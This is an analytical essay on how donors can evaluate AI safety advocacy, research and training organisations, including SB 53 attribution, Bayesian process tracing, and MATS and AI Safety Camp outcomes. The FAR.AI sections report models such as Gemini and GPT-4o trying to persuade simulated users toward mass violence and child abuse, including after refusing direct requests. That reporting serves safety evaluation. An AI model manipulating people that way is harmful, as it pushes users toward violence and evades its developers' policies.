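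Habryka expected $15 million to $25 million for the first round. Tallinn's $10 million depended on others giving as much. Besides Moskovitz's $5 million or so, two anonymous donors planned to give at least $5 million between them, the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund about $2 million each, and two individuals about $300,000 between them, for a total of about $14.3 million. Without Moskovitz, that total would have fallen to $9.3 million and, on a literal reading of the condition, the round would also have lost Tallinn's $10 million. A gift needed to meet such a condition has a strongly negative f, but a gift made after the others have passed $10 million doesn't bring in any of the conditional money.

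Lightcone Commons has since settled the first round's grants and published a report on them. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, each funder may choose whether to make their grants public.

The platform also uses displacement deliberately. A funder can give a trusted person a budget for urgent grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates money to the same project, the first $10,000 of that allocation goes back into the person's budget. Displacement is complete up to that amount, but it is harmless because the project got its money early and the person can grant the $10,000 again.

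Suppose the think tank needs $400,000 and every funder in a $20 million round wants to cover it in full. If the donor with $50,000 gives it all to the think tank beforehand, the others pay $350,000 instead of $400,000 and spend the difference on their own next choices. If the donor joins the round, the sharing rule sets their contribution to the think tank at about $1,000. The other $49,000 can go to projects that the larger funders would have left out, though the donor will owe $2,500 in fees and must have a view on which projects those are.

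## How can anyone tell whether an organisation changed a policy?

Even after working out who else would pay for a think tank, a donor needs to know whether its work changes anything. Suppose a state passes a law that makes AI companies report accidents, and the think tank says it drafted the central clause. That may be true, but a senator also chose to sponsor the bill, other groups wrote letters and hired lobbyists, a news story about a rogue AI system frightened voters, and the governor decided to sign. The think tank also has to raise next year's budget, which gives it a reason to emphasise its own role.

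Whether a campaign succeeds is a poor guide to the quality of its work. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), compares two American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, coalitions and grassroots pressure, and Congress passed a law in 2010. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions used much the same methods for more than a decade, with help from large companies and Al Gore's Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly luck.

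Some influence leaves almost no evidence. An adviser may change an official's mind in a private conversation, and the official may present the idea as the department's own. This especially affects groups that advise governments in private, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It also makes it easier for groups that achieved nothing to claim influence, since nobody can check a conversation that both sides keep confidential.

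### Why the credit adds up to more than one law

Suppose three groups campaign for the reporting law. One drafts it, one organises voters and one wins over the governor's advisers, and the law would fail if any of them dropped out. Each group's counterfactual impact is the whole law. If the law is worth $30 million, each group can correctly claim $30 million of impact, and the three claims add up to $90 million.

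This can lead donors to overspend. If each group needs $15 million, three donors acting separately each see a chance to buy $30 million of benefit for half that amount. Together they spend $45 million on a law worth $30 million. Donors can also underspend. If either of two groups could have got the law passed alone, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, and a donor might conclude that neither deserved any money.

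The right figure depends on the decision. A donor who knows that two of the groups already have their money should credit the third with the full $30 million, because the law now depends on that group. Donors deciding whether to pay for the whole campaign should compare its total cost with the law's value, counted once. An evaluator who wants shares that add up can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each group adds over every order in which the groups could have joined. Here it gives each group $10 million. But the calculation requires knowing what every combination of groups would have achieved, and an evaluator can observe only the combination that existed.

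### Tracing a contribution

Many evaluators of advocacy therefore ask the more modest question of whether a group contributed to a change at all. John Mayne, a former official in Canada's national audit office, described one way to answer it in *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 brief from ILAC, an agricultural research initiative. The evaluator must show that the theory of change is plausible and that at least some of the key people agree with it, that the group did what it planned, and that the expected results followed. The evaluator must also examine other influences, and either show that they made no significant difference or give them their share of the credit. The evaluator writes an account of the contribution, looks for its weak points, gathers more evidence about them and revises the account.

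How much a contribution analysis proves depends on how much of the causal chain the evidence covers. At the lowest level, the evaluator confirms only that the group delivered its product and relies on the theory of change for the rest. Mayne gives the example of vaccination, where confirming delivery is enough because earlier programmes have shown that vaccinated people become immune. A think tank's list of briefings is the same level of evidence, but nobody has shown that briefings on AI reliably produce laws. At the next level, the evaluator needs evidence that legislators acted differently and that the briefings were one reason. Nielsen, reviewing the method's later use, called for quality standards. Without them, a group can call any favourable account of its own work a contribution analysis.

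Process tracing examines individual clues more closely. For each step in the theory of change, the evaluator asks what traces it would have left and what else could have produced them. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* distinguishes clues that an evaluator needs to find from clues that they would love to find. If a think tank shaped a law, the law should overlap with its proposals. Political scientists call a clue that must be present a hoop test. A lack of overlap would count heavily against the claim, but overlap would prove little because other groups may have proposed the same things. An unusual phrase that had previously appeared only in the think tank's memo would be nearly conclusive, which makes it a smoking gun. Its absence would mean little, since drafters often rewrite what they receive. An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method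 Research* (2014) connects both kinds of clue to Bayesian analysis, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in.

The World Bank's evaluators used these tests to find out whether a Bank report had shaped one country's reforms. At first, a domestic think tank's ideas seemed to have mattered more than the Bank's, but the evaluators then learned that Bank officials had met the think tank about once a month. They compared successive drafts to find when each idea first appeared. Many ideas in the Bank's early drafts were missing from the think tank's early documents but later appeared in the think tank's report. The country's head of state had also cited the Bank in an official speech, which the evaluators had not expected. This is fairly good evidence, but the evaluators work for the Bank and were unable to interview the national officials involved.

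Both methods start with a group and look for its effects, whereas outcome harvesting starts with the changes. BetterEvaluation's *Outcome harvesting* explains that the evaluator collects evidence of what people or institutions now do differently, then works backwards to find out whether the group contributed. Someone who knows about the change but is independent of the group should then confirm the account. This suits policy work, where the most important result may be unplanned, but it can easily miss campaigns that failed, because it only examines changes that happened.

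### How far one clue should move an evaluator

Some evaluators put numbers on these judgements. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes a version that evaluators applied to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana, and Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016), in *Clearing the fog*, applied a similar one to claims of policy influence in Uganda. The rule for each clue is:

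Odds after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if the claim is true ÷ chance of the clue if it is false)

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the think tank shaped the reporting clause, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. The evaluator then finds an unusual phrase from the think tank's memo in the bill. The chance of finding such a phrase was perhaps 60% if the think tank shaped the clause and perhaps 5% if it didn't. Since 60% is 12 times 5%, finding the phrase multiplies the odds by 12, to 5.1, and raises the probability to 84%.

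The probability would rise only to 34% if a university had circulated the same phrase a year earlier, because there might then be a 50% chance of finding the phrase in the bill even if the claim is false. Or suppose the phrase was unique to the memo, but the aide who wrote the clause has no record of receiving the memo. If the chance of there being no record is 10% when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, the probability falls from 84% to 46%.

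These numbers are invented, and real ones would also be guesses. The World Bank's evaluators recommend giving the final verdict in words, such as "very probably" for about 80%, unless someone can measure the chances properly. The exercise is still useful because it makes the evaluator estimate how often the clue would appear if the claim were false, which groups rarely do in their own accounts. The evaluator also has to check that the clues are independent. If two aides from one office tell the same story after discussing it, they should count as little more than one witness.

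### Judging the organisation instead of the campaign

Teles and Schmitt doubt that any method can reliably evaluate a single campaign, because chance plays too large a part and opponents adapt. Mass phone calls to Congress, for instance, worked well until everyone organised them. Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge advocates instead on their strategic capacity, which is their ability to notice political shifts, understand their opponents and change course. A plan with neat milestones is weak evidence of this capacity, since it only covers what the group will do if events go as expected. They also advise funders to back many different groups and judge the results together over the longest practical period.

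In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. A group needs a bullet loaded, but when it fires is mostly luck. In AI policy, the bullet might be a draft law ready when an accident makes legislators want one. If the draft went unused for ten years, that would not show that writing it was a waste.

The danger is that funders will reward reputation. Teles and Schmitt think an organisation's standing among its peers is probably the most important thing for an evaluator to know, but admit it is also the hardest to learn. Peers may judge a group too harshly if they compete with it for money, or too generously if they are its friends. In a field as small as AI governance, five people may praise a group because they all heard the same story about it. A new group has no reputation to judge. And if a group with excellent strategic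 capacity can go ten years without visible results, a funder who has misjudged a group may never find out.

Three staff members of the Walton Family Foundation, which funds education reform in the United States, replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that funders can evaluate advocacy with hard evidence. They ask each grantee to state in advance who will change what, by how much and when, and how anyone will know. Their main example is a report on teacher evaluation that the foundation helped fund. The US education secretary cited it in a speech, which they took as clear evidence of impact. For a later report, they counted press coverage and downloads, the kind of count that Teles calls a vanity metric. The speech, coverage and downloads show that people noticed the reports, but not that any school district changed how it treated its teachers.

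Still, the Walton method lets a sceptic check whether a prediction came true, which pure judgement does not. Funders could ask for similarly checkable evidence of strategic capacity. They could ask a group about a plan that failed and look at documents from the time to see what it did next. Before naming the group, they could ask officials whose advice those officials had used. They could also interview opposing lobbyists, who have good reason to know which groups cause them trouble. In a reply to evaluators in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt said that studying the forces against a change was at least as important as counting steps towards it. Funders should raise their rating of groups that do well on these checks and lower their rating of those that do badly, regardless of how well known each group is.

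### Who shaped California's SB 53?

California's SB 53 makes large AI developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and makes developers of the most advanced models report serious incidents to the state. It is a good test case because the public record includes several drafts, letters from supporters and opponents, and detailed committee reports.

Before SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have created a state board to oversee the developers of the most powerful models and required outside audits. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, the bill passed the legislature with broad support, but technology companies' trade groups fought it and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, shared their concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to report on how to regulate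 such models. Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it that September.

Three outside groups sponsored the new bill: Encode, a youth-led non-profit; the Secure AI Project; and Economic Security California Action. In California, sponsors usually help write a bill and lobby for it. On the day Newsom signed, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described a multi-year campaign led by Senator Wiener and the three sponsors. Its affiliate, the Economic Security Project (2025), said in a release the same day that the law followed the recommendations of Newsom's experts. Wiener's office also credited those recommendations in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. The Assembly committee's list of supporters has more than 50 entries, three of which are versions of Encode's name. Any of the others, including Redwood Research and Apart Research, could truthfully tell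 donors it had supported a bill that became law.

The drafts help to separate these claims. The Senate approved an early version by 37 votes to 0. In July, three weeks after the experts published their report, Wiener announced amendments that expanded the bill. Encode AI (2025) welcomed them and said that they drew on the experts' recommendations. Then, in early September, the bill shrank. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the cuts, which include the following:

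| Subject | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Annual revenue above which the strictest rules apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
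| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Published | Summarised confidentially for the state |

The committee says that these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. This is close to a smoking gun, because a neutral official recorded the reason at the time and had nothing to gain from crediting the opposition. But the statement does not show which opponents succeeded. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups thanked legislators for the improvements but complained that the bill still depended on the size of the developer rather than the danger of the model. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million moved the bill further from what they wanted. Someone else may have asked for that change, or Wiener may have made it to protect smaller companies.

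There is also good evidence that the experts influenced the law. The incident reports and the reports on each new model match their recommendations, and the timing fits. But SB 1047 had already included safety plans, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster, so the experts' report cannot be the source of everything in the law. Wiener's office was right that the law enacts recommendations from the report, but it doesn't enact all of them. The experts had also stressed independent evaluation, and the final bill dropped the audits that would have provided it.

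The sponsors clearly pass the hoop test, because the committee names all three. It is harder to show what they changed. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in the same year, so the main ideas were not unique to California's sponsors. A private memo containing a clause that later appeared in the bill would be much better evidence, as would testimony from Wiener's staff about what each group did.

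The record also does not show that the sponsors persuaded Newsom to sign. His veto in 2024 had shown that he was a bigger obstacle than the legislature. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that more than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to him in support of the bill, and that Encode was one of the main organisers. But by September he also had a weaker bill to consider, a report from his own experts and support for signing from Anthropic, a major AI developer. Each of these gave him a reason to sign even without the letter.

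Using the World Bank evaluators' vocabulary, reasonable verdicts would be:

| Claim | Best public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The three sponsors contributed to the bill | Official sponsorship | Almost certainly |
| Opponents weakened it | The committee's reason for the cuts | Almost certainly |
| Newsom's experts shaped the reporting rules | Matching content and timing | Very probably |
| The sponsors' campaign changed Newsom's decision | The coalition's letter | As likely as not |
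| The bill would have failed without one particular sponsor | None | No basis for a verdict |

The best-documented change to the text therefore came from the bill's opponents, partly because committee reports explain amendments better than they explain a bill's origins. The sponsors may deserve credit for continuing to pursue a bill after the veto and for accepting the loss of the audits to get the rest, the kind of adaptation Teles and Schmitt value. But a donor who wanted to reward one sponsor for this would still need to find out which of them was responsible.

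It is also unclear how much the law changed what companies do. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that the bill would formalise practices that it and many competitors already followed. It argued that, without the law, competition might push companies to disclose less. If so, most of the law's benefit lies in preventing that decline, and an evaluator must also estimate how much companies would have disclosed without the law.

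### Claims about Brussels and Washington

Mowshowitz's high confidence in the Future Society, described earlier, rests on the claim that it helped bring the most advanced general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Dickens's objection to its publications is compatible with that claim, since a group could widen the Act's scope without mentioning extinction.

To test the claim, an evaluator would first check whether the Future Society had proposed covering such models before the official drafts did. If it had not, the claim would be very doubtful. The evaluator would then look for the Future Society's wording in the negotiators' texts and ask the negotiators where they got it. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is an obvious alternative explanation, because it gave every legislator a reason to think about general-purpose models while the Act was still under negotiation. Testimony from unnamed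 sources is some evidence, but readers cannot tell whether those sources considered this possibility or had a stake in the answer.

The case for the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) is harder to test. Founders Pledge says the group commissions reports on how bodies such as the US National Security Council could respond better to AI, and that it could influence major actors' decisions. The public profile names no decision that changed as a result, so an evaluator has nothing to trace. For donors, the recommendation is better read as a prediction about EIP than as a record of its influence.

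Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* has a similar limitation. It describes ten grants totalling $1.67 million from the charity's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. One provided $50,000 for roundtables and briefings for US officials on American and Chinese experts' discussions of advanced AI, and another provided $250,000 for talks on AI among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The report gives the purpose of each grant and the people it should reach, which would satisfy only the lowest level of contribution analysis. Founders Pledge may be unable to publish more because the diplomacy is confidential, but it could ask officials privately, a year later, what they had done differently, and publish the number who could give an example.

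### A campaign that got the result it paid for

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to discourage politicians from regulating AI. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the PAC spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, in a race for Congress.

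If the group had promised its donors only that Bores would lose, it could have reported a success, because he did. But he lost to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed aggressive federal regulation of AI companies, so the campaign got no closer to its goal.

It is unclear whether the money caused Bores's defeat. Levine, in *how to evaluate advocacy*, cites a study of American lobbying in which money explained only about 5% of the variation in results. The study did not cover elections, but it is a reason not to assume that the heavy spending caused the outcome.

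The campaign also helped its opponents. After a backlash among OpenAI's staff, Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation, and another major donor made it known that he regretted giving. The super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Groups that favour regulation raised more money, partly from employees of AI companies. One of them gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener's own run for Congress. Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, which has some interest in the story because it says its reporting helped to provoke the backlash. They mainly blame the group's judgement, because they think it should have foreseen the incidents with rogue AI systems and the backlash that followed. They also think that no amount of money could overcome voters' wish for regulation, so a better-run campaign for the same positions might have failed too.

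### When advocacy makes things worse

Groups that want stricter rules can provoke opponents in the same way. Universalia's *Pushing for Change* (2021) points out that all advocacy meets some resistance. The existence of opponents therefore does not show that a campaign did harm. The harm depends on how much opposition the campaign added. Leading the Future appeared after SB 1047 and while SB 53 was still before the legislature, but AI companies had enough at stake that they might have organised anyway.

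Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a state law worth $100 million by five percentage points, an expected benefit of $5 million. If the campaign also alarms the industry enough to lower the chance of a national law worth $1 billion by one percentage point, it does $10 million of expected harm, for a net expected loss of $5 million. An evaluator who studied only the state law would still record a contribution and might recommend the group to donors.

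Teles and Schmitt warn that an early victory can alert opponents before a movement is strong enough to withstand them. A modest law may also persuade politicians that they have dealt with a problem, and leave the activists who won it with no energy to ask for more. California's SB 53 could have this effect, although legislators can still amend it. The law also stops cities and counties from making their own rules for the most advanced AI models, though this matters little if they would not have made any.

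Some laws do harm through their own provisions. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 argued that criminals or foreign governments might steal the risk summaries that companies send to the state, which could make everyone less safe. An evaluator should check such claims, because opponents have reason to exaggerate the dangers and supporters have as much reason to play them down.

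A law can also be undone after groups have claimed credit for it. Teles and Schmitt contrast airline deregulation, which lasted despite strong opposition, with the American tax reform of 1986, which later Congresses gradually undid. They suggest that funders ask whether a group has a plan to protect its wins. For SB 53, some evidence will be available from January 2027, when California's emergency office must begin publishing yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. Most of the law's incident categories require actual harm, so a summary with no incidents could mean that the models were safe, that companies failed to report, or that near misses fell outside the definition.

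## What counts as evidence for research and training organisations?

A think tank can at least point to a law and argue about its share of the credit. A research group usually has papers to show, and a training programme has a list of former participants. Neither tells a donor directly whether AI has become less dangerous. The usual kinds of evidence for research groups differ in how many steps separate them from that goal. The most distant comes first here:

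| Evidence | What it shows | How a group can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and citations | The group finishes work that other researchers notice | Spreading one result over several papers, or citing friends |
| Expert opinion | Informed people think the work is promising | Asking experts who know the group or have seen only its plans |
| Use by companies or governments | Someone with power found the work useful | Counting a download or a new contract as adoption |
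| Changed behaviour of AI systems in public use | A real system became safer in some respect | Comparing it with its worst earlier version and ignoring later ones |

Evidence lower in the table isn't always more reliable. Anyone can count a group's citations, but it takes careful work to find out why a company changed its model.

### Reading the research

The obvious way to judge a research group is to read its research. From 2016 to 2021, an evaluator who posted on forums as Larks did this every year for much of the field. Larks looked at each organisation's reserves to see how urgently it needed money, and weighed its research from that year against its budget. This comparison gave a sense of average rather than marginal cost-effectiveness. But readers could check Larks's opinions against the papers, and Larks applied roughly the same standard to every group.

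Larks also had a job, and the amount of reading grew with the field. For example, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, searched for work from 2020 to 2025 on how to run and report AI tests, a small part of the field, and found 748 candidate papers. At an hour each, those would take one person almost 19 working weeks to read. Later overviews have been less ambitious. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a grant of $5,000 to a research consultancy to update its 2023 survey of research agendas. A donor can learn from such a survey who is working on what, but not which group would make the best use of another $50,000.

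An evaluator who can't read everything has to rely on other people's reactions. Citations are the easiest to count, but researchers also cite papers to criticise them. Author lists can mislead too. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) has 48 authors and offers co-authorship to people who contribute significantly to its shared database of AI test results. This is a fair reward, but dozens of organisations can list the same paper among their output.

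Expert reviewers look at the work more closely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names FAR.AI, which Founders Pledge also recommends, as one of 11 grantees chosen from more than 100 proposals. But the reviewers judged a plan, and a good plan may produce nothing useful. When FAR.AI gives grants itself, it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has little capacity to assess applicants. If another funder then treats a FAR.AI grant as a sign of quality, that funder counts the nominator's opinion a second time.

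Officials who hire a group have more at stake than a reviewer, because they will have to use what it produces. *From Discovery to Deployment*, an update from FAR.AI, reports that the European Commission gave the group a contract to assess how advanced models could add to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The contract is good evidence that the Commission thinks FAR.AI is competent, but the Commission awarded it before FAR.AI did the work, so it can't show that any company will have to change a model as a result.

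### What FAR.AI found in Gemini

FAR.AI's best-known claim to have changed a model comes from its Attempt to Persuade Eval. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which measures whether a model tries to talk people into harmful things, whether or not it succeeds. It uses 600 statements written with the help of AI models, 100 in each of six categories, ranging from harmless opinions to incitement to violent crime. The testers tell a model to argue for one of these statements. A second model plays a user who rates the statement no higher than 20 out of 100 for truth, and the two exchange messages for three rounds. A third model then judges whether each of the first model's messages was an attempt to persuade.

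The automated judge is reasonably trustworthy. It agreed with the majority of three researchers on 84% of a sample of messages they labelled. The team also tried five judges and two simulated users on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's rate of attempts on the most harmful topics ranged from 56% to 74%, so the exact figure depends on the set-up but the general finding doesn't. Begmuratov (2026) repeated part of the test for a BlueDot course. *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs* reports that four freely available models argued for conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases. Someone outside FAR.AI could therefore use the method, but the repeat didn't check the results for Gemini or for the most harmful topics.

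On those topics, which include mass murder and the abuse of children, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 attempted persuasion in about 30% of cases, while some other models, such as OpenAI's o3, nearly always refused. GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with such acts, but tried to persuade someone else to commit them in 59 cases out of 100. OpenAI had evidently trained it to refuse requests for help with these acts but not requests to persuade others to commit them.

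Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro during the research, in March, May and June 2025. The May version very often attempted persuasion on extreme topics, against Google's policy, and FAR.AI reported this to Google. FAR.AI tested the June version in August and found that its rate of attempts was about 50 percentage points lower for both physical violence and the sexual assault of minors. Kowal and colleagues partly attribute the improvement to their research.

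### How much of the credit belongs to FAR.AI?

Founders Pledge used this episode to support its 2026 grant to FAR.AI, but its summary is stronger than the original documents in several places. Founders Pledge says Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence while refusing the same request made directly. The users were simulated, and the experiment comparing the two kinds of request used GPT-4o, not Gemini. Gemini may well have behaved the same way, since FAR.AI says leading models refuse nearly all such direct requests.

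Founders Pledge also says Google built its own manipulation tests after the disclosure. That order is right, but Google attributes the tests to other work. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, attributed this to research Google had already done. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) traced the tests to a 2024 paper on persuasive AI and an early 2025 paper on simulated users, both published before FAR.AI's study. FAR.AI's report could still have made the project more urgent inside Google.

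*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies in which more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India talked to an AI system or read ordinary material about topics such as investments and dietary supplements. King says the research does not cover dangerous topics such as terrorism and child safety, which Google tests separately. Donors therefore can't use these studies to judge whether Google fixed the problem that FAR.AI had found.

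The fall of "over 50 percentage points" seems to come from *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), FAR.AI's announcement of the study. The announcement gives the figure for extreme topics in general, whereas the paper gives a fall of about 50 points for two of the five kinds of extreme topic, as examples. FAR.AI also says in the announcement that Google quickly started work on the problem for future models. This is useful testimony, but FAR.AI benefits from the story.

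A bigger difficulty is that Gemini's behaviour had already changed a lot between March and May, before FAR.AI reported the May results. If such changes are common, the fall is weaker evidence that the disclosure improved the June version, as the odds rule from the previous section shows. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that the disclosure helped, and that a fall this large had an 80% chance of appearing if it did. If versions normally behaved alike, the chance of such a fall without the disclosure might be only 5%, and seeing it would raise the evaluator's probability to 94%. If large swings are common and that chance is 30%, the probability rises only to 73%.

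Founders Pledge mentions the earlier improvement but not the later reversal, which was reported months before it published its account. In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those about mass murder and child abuse. On the most harmful topics, its compliance rate was about 90% on the low setting for reasoning effort and 25% on the high one, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt told the model to argue as if its life depended on it and described the exercise as research. When the team removed both statements, the model still tried to persuade in 75% of cases. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had fallen below 10%.

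Google's own results partly support this. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, though not with significantly more success. But outside testers sent an earlier version about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and found few overtly harmful replies. The findings are compatible if, unlike FAR.AI's prompts, few of these directly ordered the model to persuade someone.

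FAR.AI clearly found a real flaw and probably helped get one version of Gemini improved. There is no good evidence that it made Google's models safer for long or reduced harm to anyone. Google could settle part of the question by saying when it received the report and what it changed. Without that information, an evaluator could compare the topics FAR.AI reported with similar ones it didn't. If only the reported topics improved, the disclosure would be a much more likely cause.

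The reversal weakens FAR.AI's record but may strengthen the case for the grant, which pays for tests that the EU AI Office could use. A company's voluntary fix may not carry over to the next release, whereas a regulator could require the same test for each release.

### The EvalEval Coalition's data standard

A technical standard's value depends mostly on who uses it. The EvalEval Coalition, another Founders Pledge grantee, wants evaluators to record AI test results in a common format, because the same model can get very different scores on what looks like the same test. Researchers have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam for AI models. The difference came from the software that ran the exam.

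A record in the coalition's format lists who ran a test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and how to interpret the score. It can also include every question and answer. Batzner and colleagues wrote programs that convert results from common testing software, and by May 2026 their database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. The database's size is weak evidence of its usefulness, because contributors can fill it with scores copied from public leaderboards. Better evidence comes from an error the format helped the team catch. When they reran fourteen published tests on three models, they found that some official answers were blank and had scored zero.

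Reuel and colleagues, who built the dashboard that Founders Pledge is funding, found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, and that 98.2% of model-test pairs had a score reported by only one party. (They give the total number of results as both 101,843 and 101,955.) But a format cannot supply information that nobody recorded. Batzner and colleagues say that the format's value depends on broad adoption, and that companies may still leave out important details.

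This is why the reported adoption by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be so important, but the public evidence for it is thin. Founders Pledge writes "CAISI has adopted the schema" and gives no date, document or example. In a separate entry on the coalition, it describes what government agencies need but doesn't say that any of them uses the standard. "Adopted" could mean that CAISI stores all its results in the format and asks companies to do the same, or that one of its engineers tried a converter. The software that Batzner and colleagues support includes Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute created, but anyone can convert an Inspect file without the institute's involvement.

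A donor could ask the coalition to name a CAISI project that uses the standard, and ask CAISI what the standard lets it do that it couldn't do before. If staff can name a decision they made differently because two results had become comparable, that would be strong evidence that the standard is useful. If they have only changed how they store files, the coalition has saved them some time. In either case, the grant pays for the dashboard, and CAISI's use of the format is weak evidence that policymakers will read the dashboard.

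### Would the trainees have entered the field anyway?

Training programmes have a selection problem because they admit able people who already want to work on AI safety, many of whom would have entered the field without help. Suppose a programme spends $2 million on 100 people, and 78 of them work in the field two years later, at an apparent cost of about $26,000 per researcher. If 60 of them would have entered anyway, the programme added only 18, at about $111,000 each. It may also have made the other 60 better at their jobs, which employment figures don't measure. But if employers had a fixed number of vacancies, some of the 18 took jobs that other people would have filled. The Center for AI Safety had to guess at these effects when it modelled its own programmes, as described earlier.

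MATS, one of the largest programmes, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of everyone who took part from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, of whom 72 (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 78% said they worked on AI safety, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. The "independent researcher" category can include anyone from a person with a funded project to someone between jobs.

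The true share for all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who did not reply worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. Alumni who have left the field probably have less reason to reply, so the true share is more likely to be below 78% than above it.

The survey also asked what difference MATS had made. Only 8% said it had made a publication of theirs "much higher" in quality. But one respondent said that Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, would not exist without MATS. If that is right, this single outcome might justify the cost of several cohorts, yet it would not show up in an average over all alumni. Still, this is one person's opinion about what would have happened without MATS, and the founders might have met somewhere else.

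*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a critical review of such evidence, counts MATS among the most transparent programmes it examined, but objects that MATS had no comparison group and combined outcomes "possibly" due to the programme with those "probably" due to it. The review also describes Chris Clay's collection of more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships. Clay had publicly asked for someone to work out what proportion would have entered the field anyway, but the reviewer could find nobody who had done so.

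A newer survey from the third quarter of 2025 has the same weakness. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes 123 replies, most of them from recent cohorts. It warns that successful and engaged alumni were much more likely to take part, and that respondents' views of what MATS did for them are subjective.

MATS may now be better able to measure its programme's effect. In summer 2026 it began to review applications centrally, whereas each research stream used to choose its own fellows. If the reviewers score all applicants on one scale, MATS can compare those who just got in with those who just missed. Both groups wanted a place and looked about equally able, so a later difference between them would probably be due to the programme. Rejected applicants may ignore a survey, but researchers can look up many of their jobs online. The comparison would need several cohorts, because with 20 people in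 each group, even a difference between success rates of 80% and 60% could easily be due to chance.

AI Safety Camp, a cheaper programme in which teams work on a project with a mentor for a few weeks, paid for an outside assessment. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants and tracked what they did next. They treated the camp's main product as new researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and estimated that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. For an edition with 130 participants, that would be six to 13 people. The organisers' funding appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, quoted a preliminary figure from the assessment of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. If half of those researchers would have entered the field anyway, the cost per additional researcher would be $24,000 to $60,000.

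An outside assessment is better than a survey that a programme runs on itself, but this assessor had ties to the camp. The camp commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, whose directors had attended the camp. The firm disclosed this and said that its investigation was independent.

The camp's 5% to 10% and the 78% for MATS measure different things, so they don't show that MATS is ten times as good. The MATS figure includes everyone who now works in the field, even those who were already on their way there, while the camp's figure is an attempt to count only the researchers it produced. MATS also takes people further into a career, whereas the camp mainly introduces them to the subject. To compare the two, donors would need an estimate of the additional researchers each programme produces per dollar, with some allowance for how good those researchers are.

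### When safety research speeds up AI

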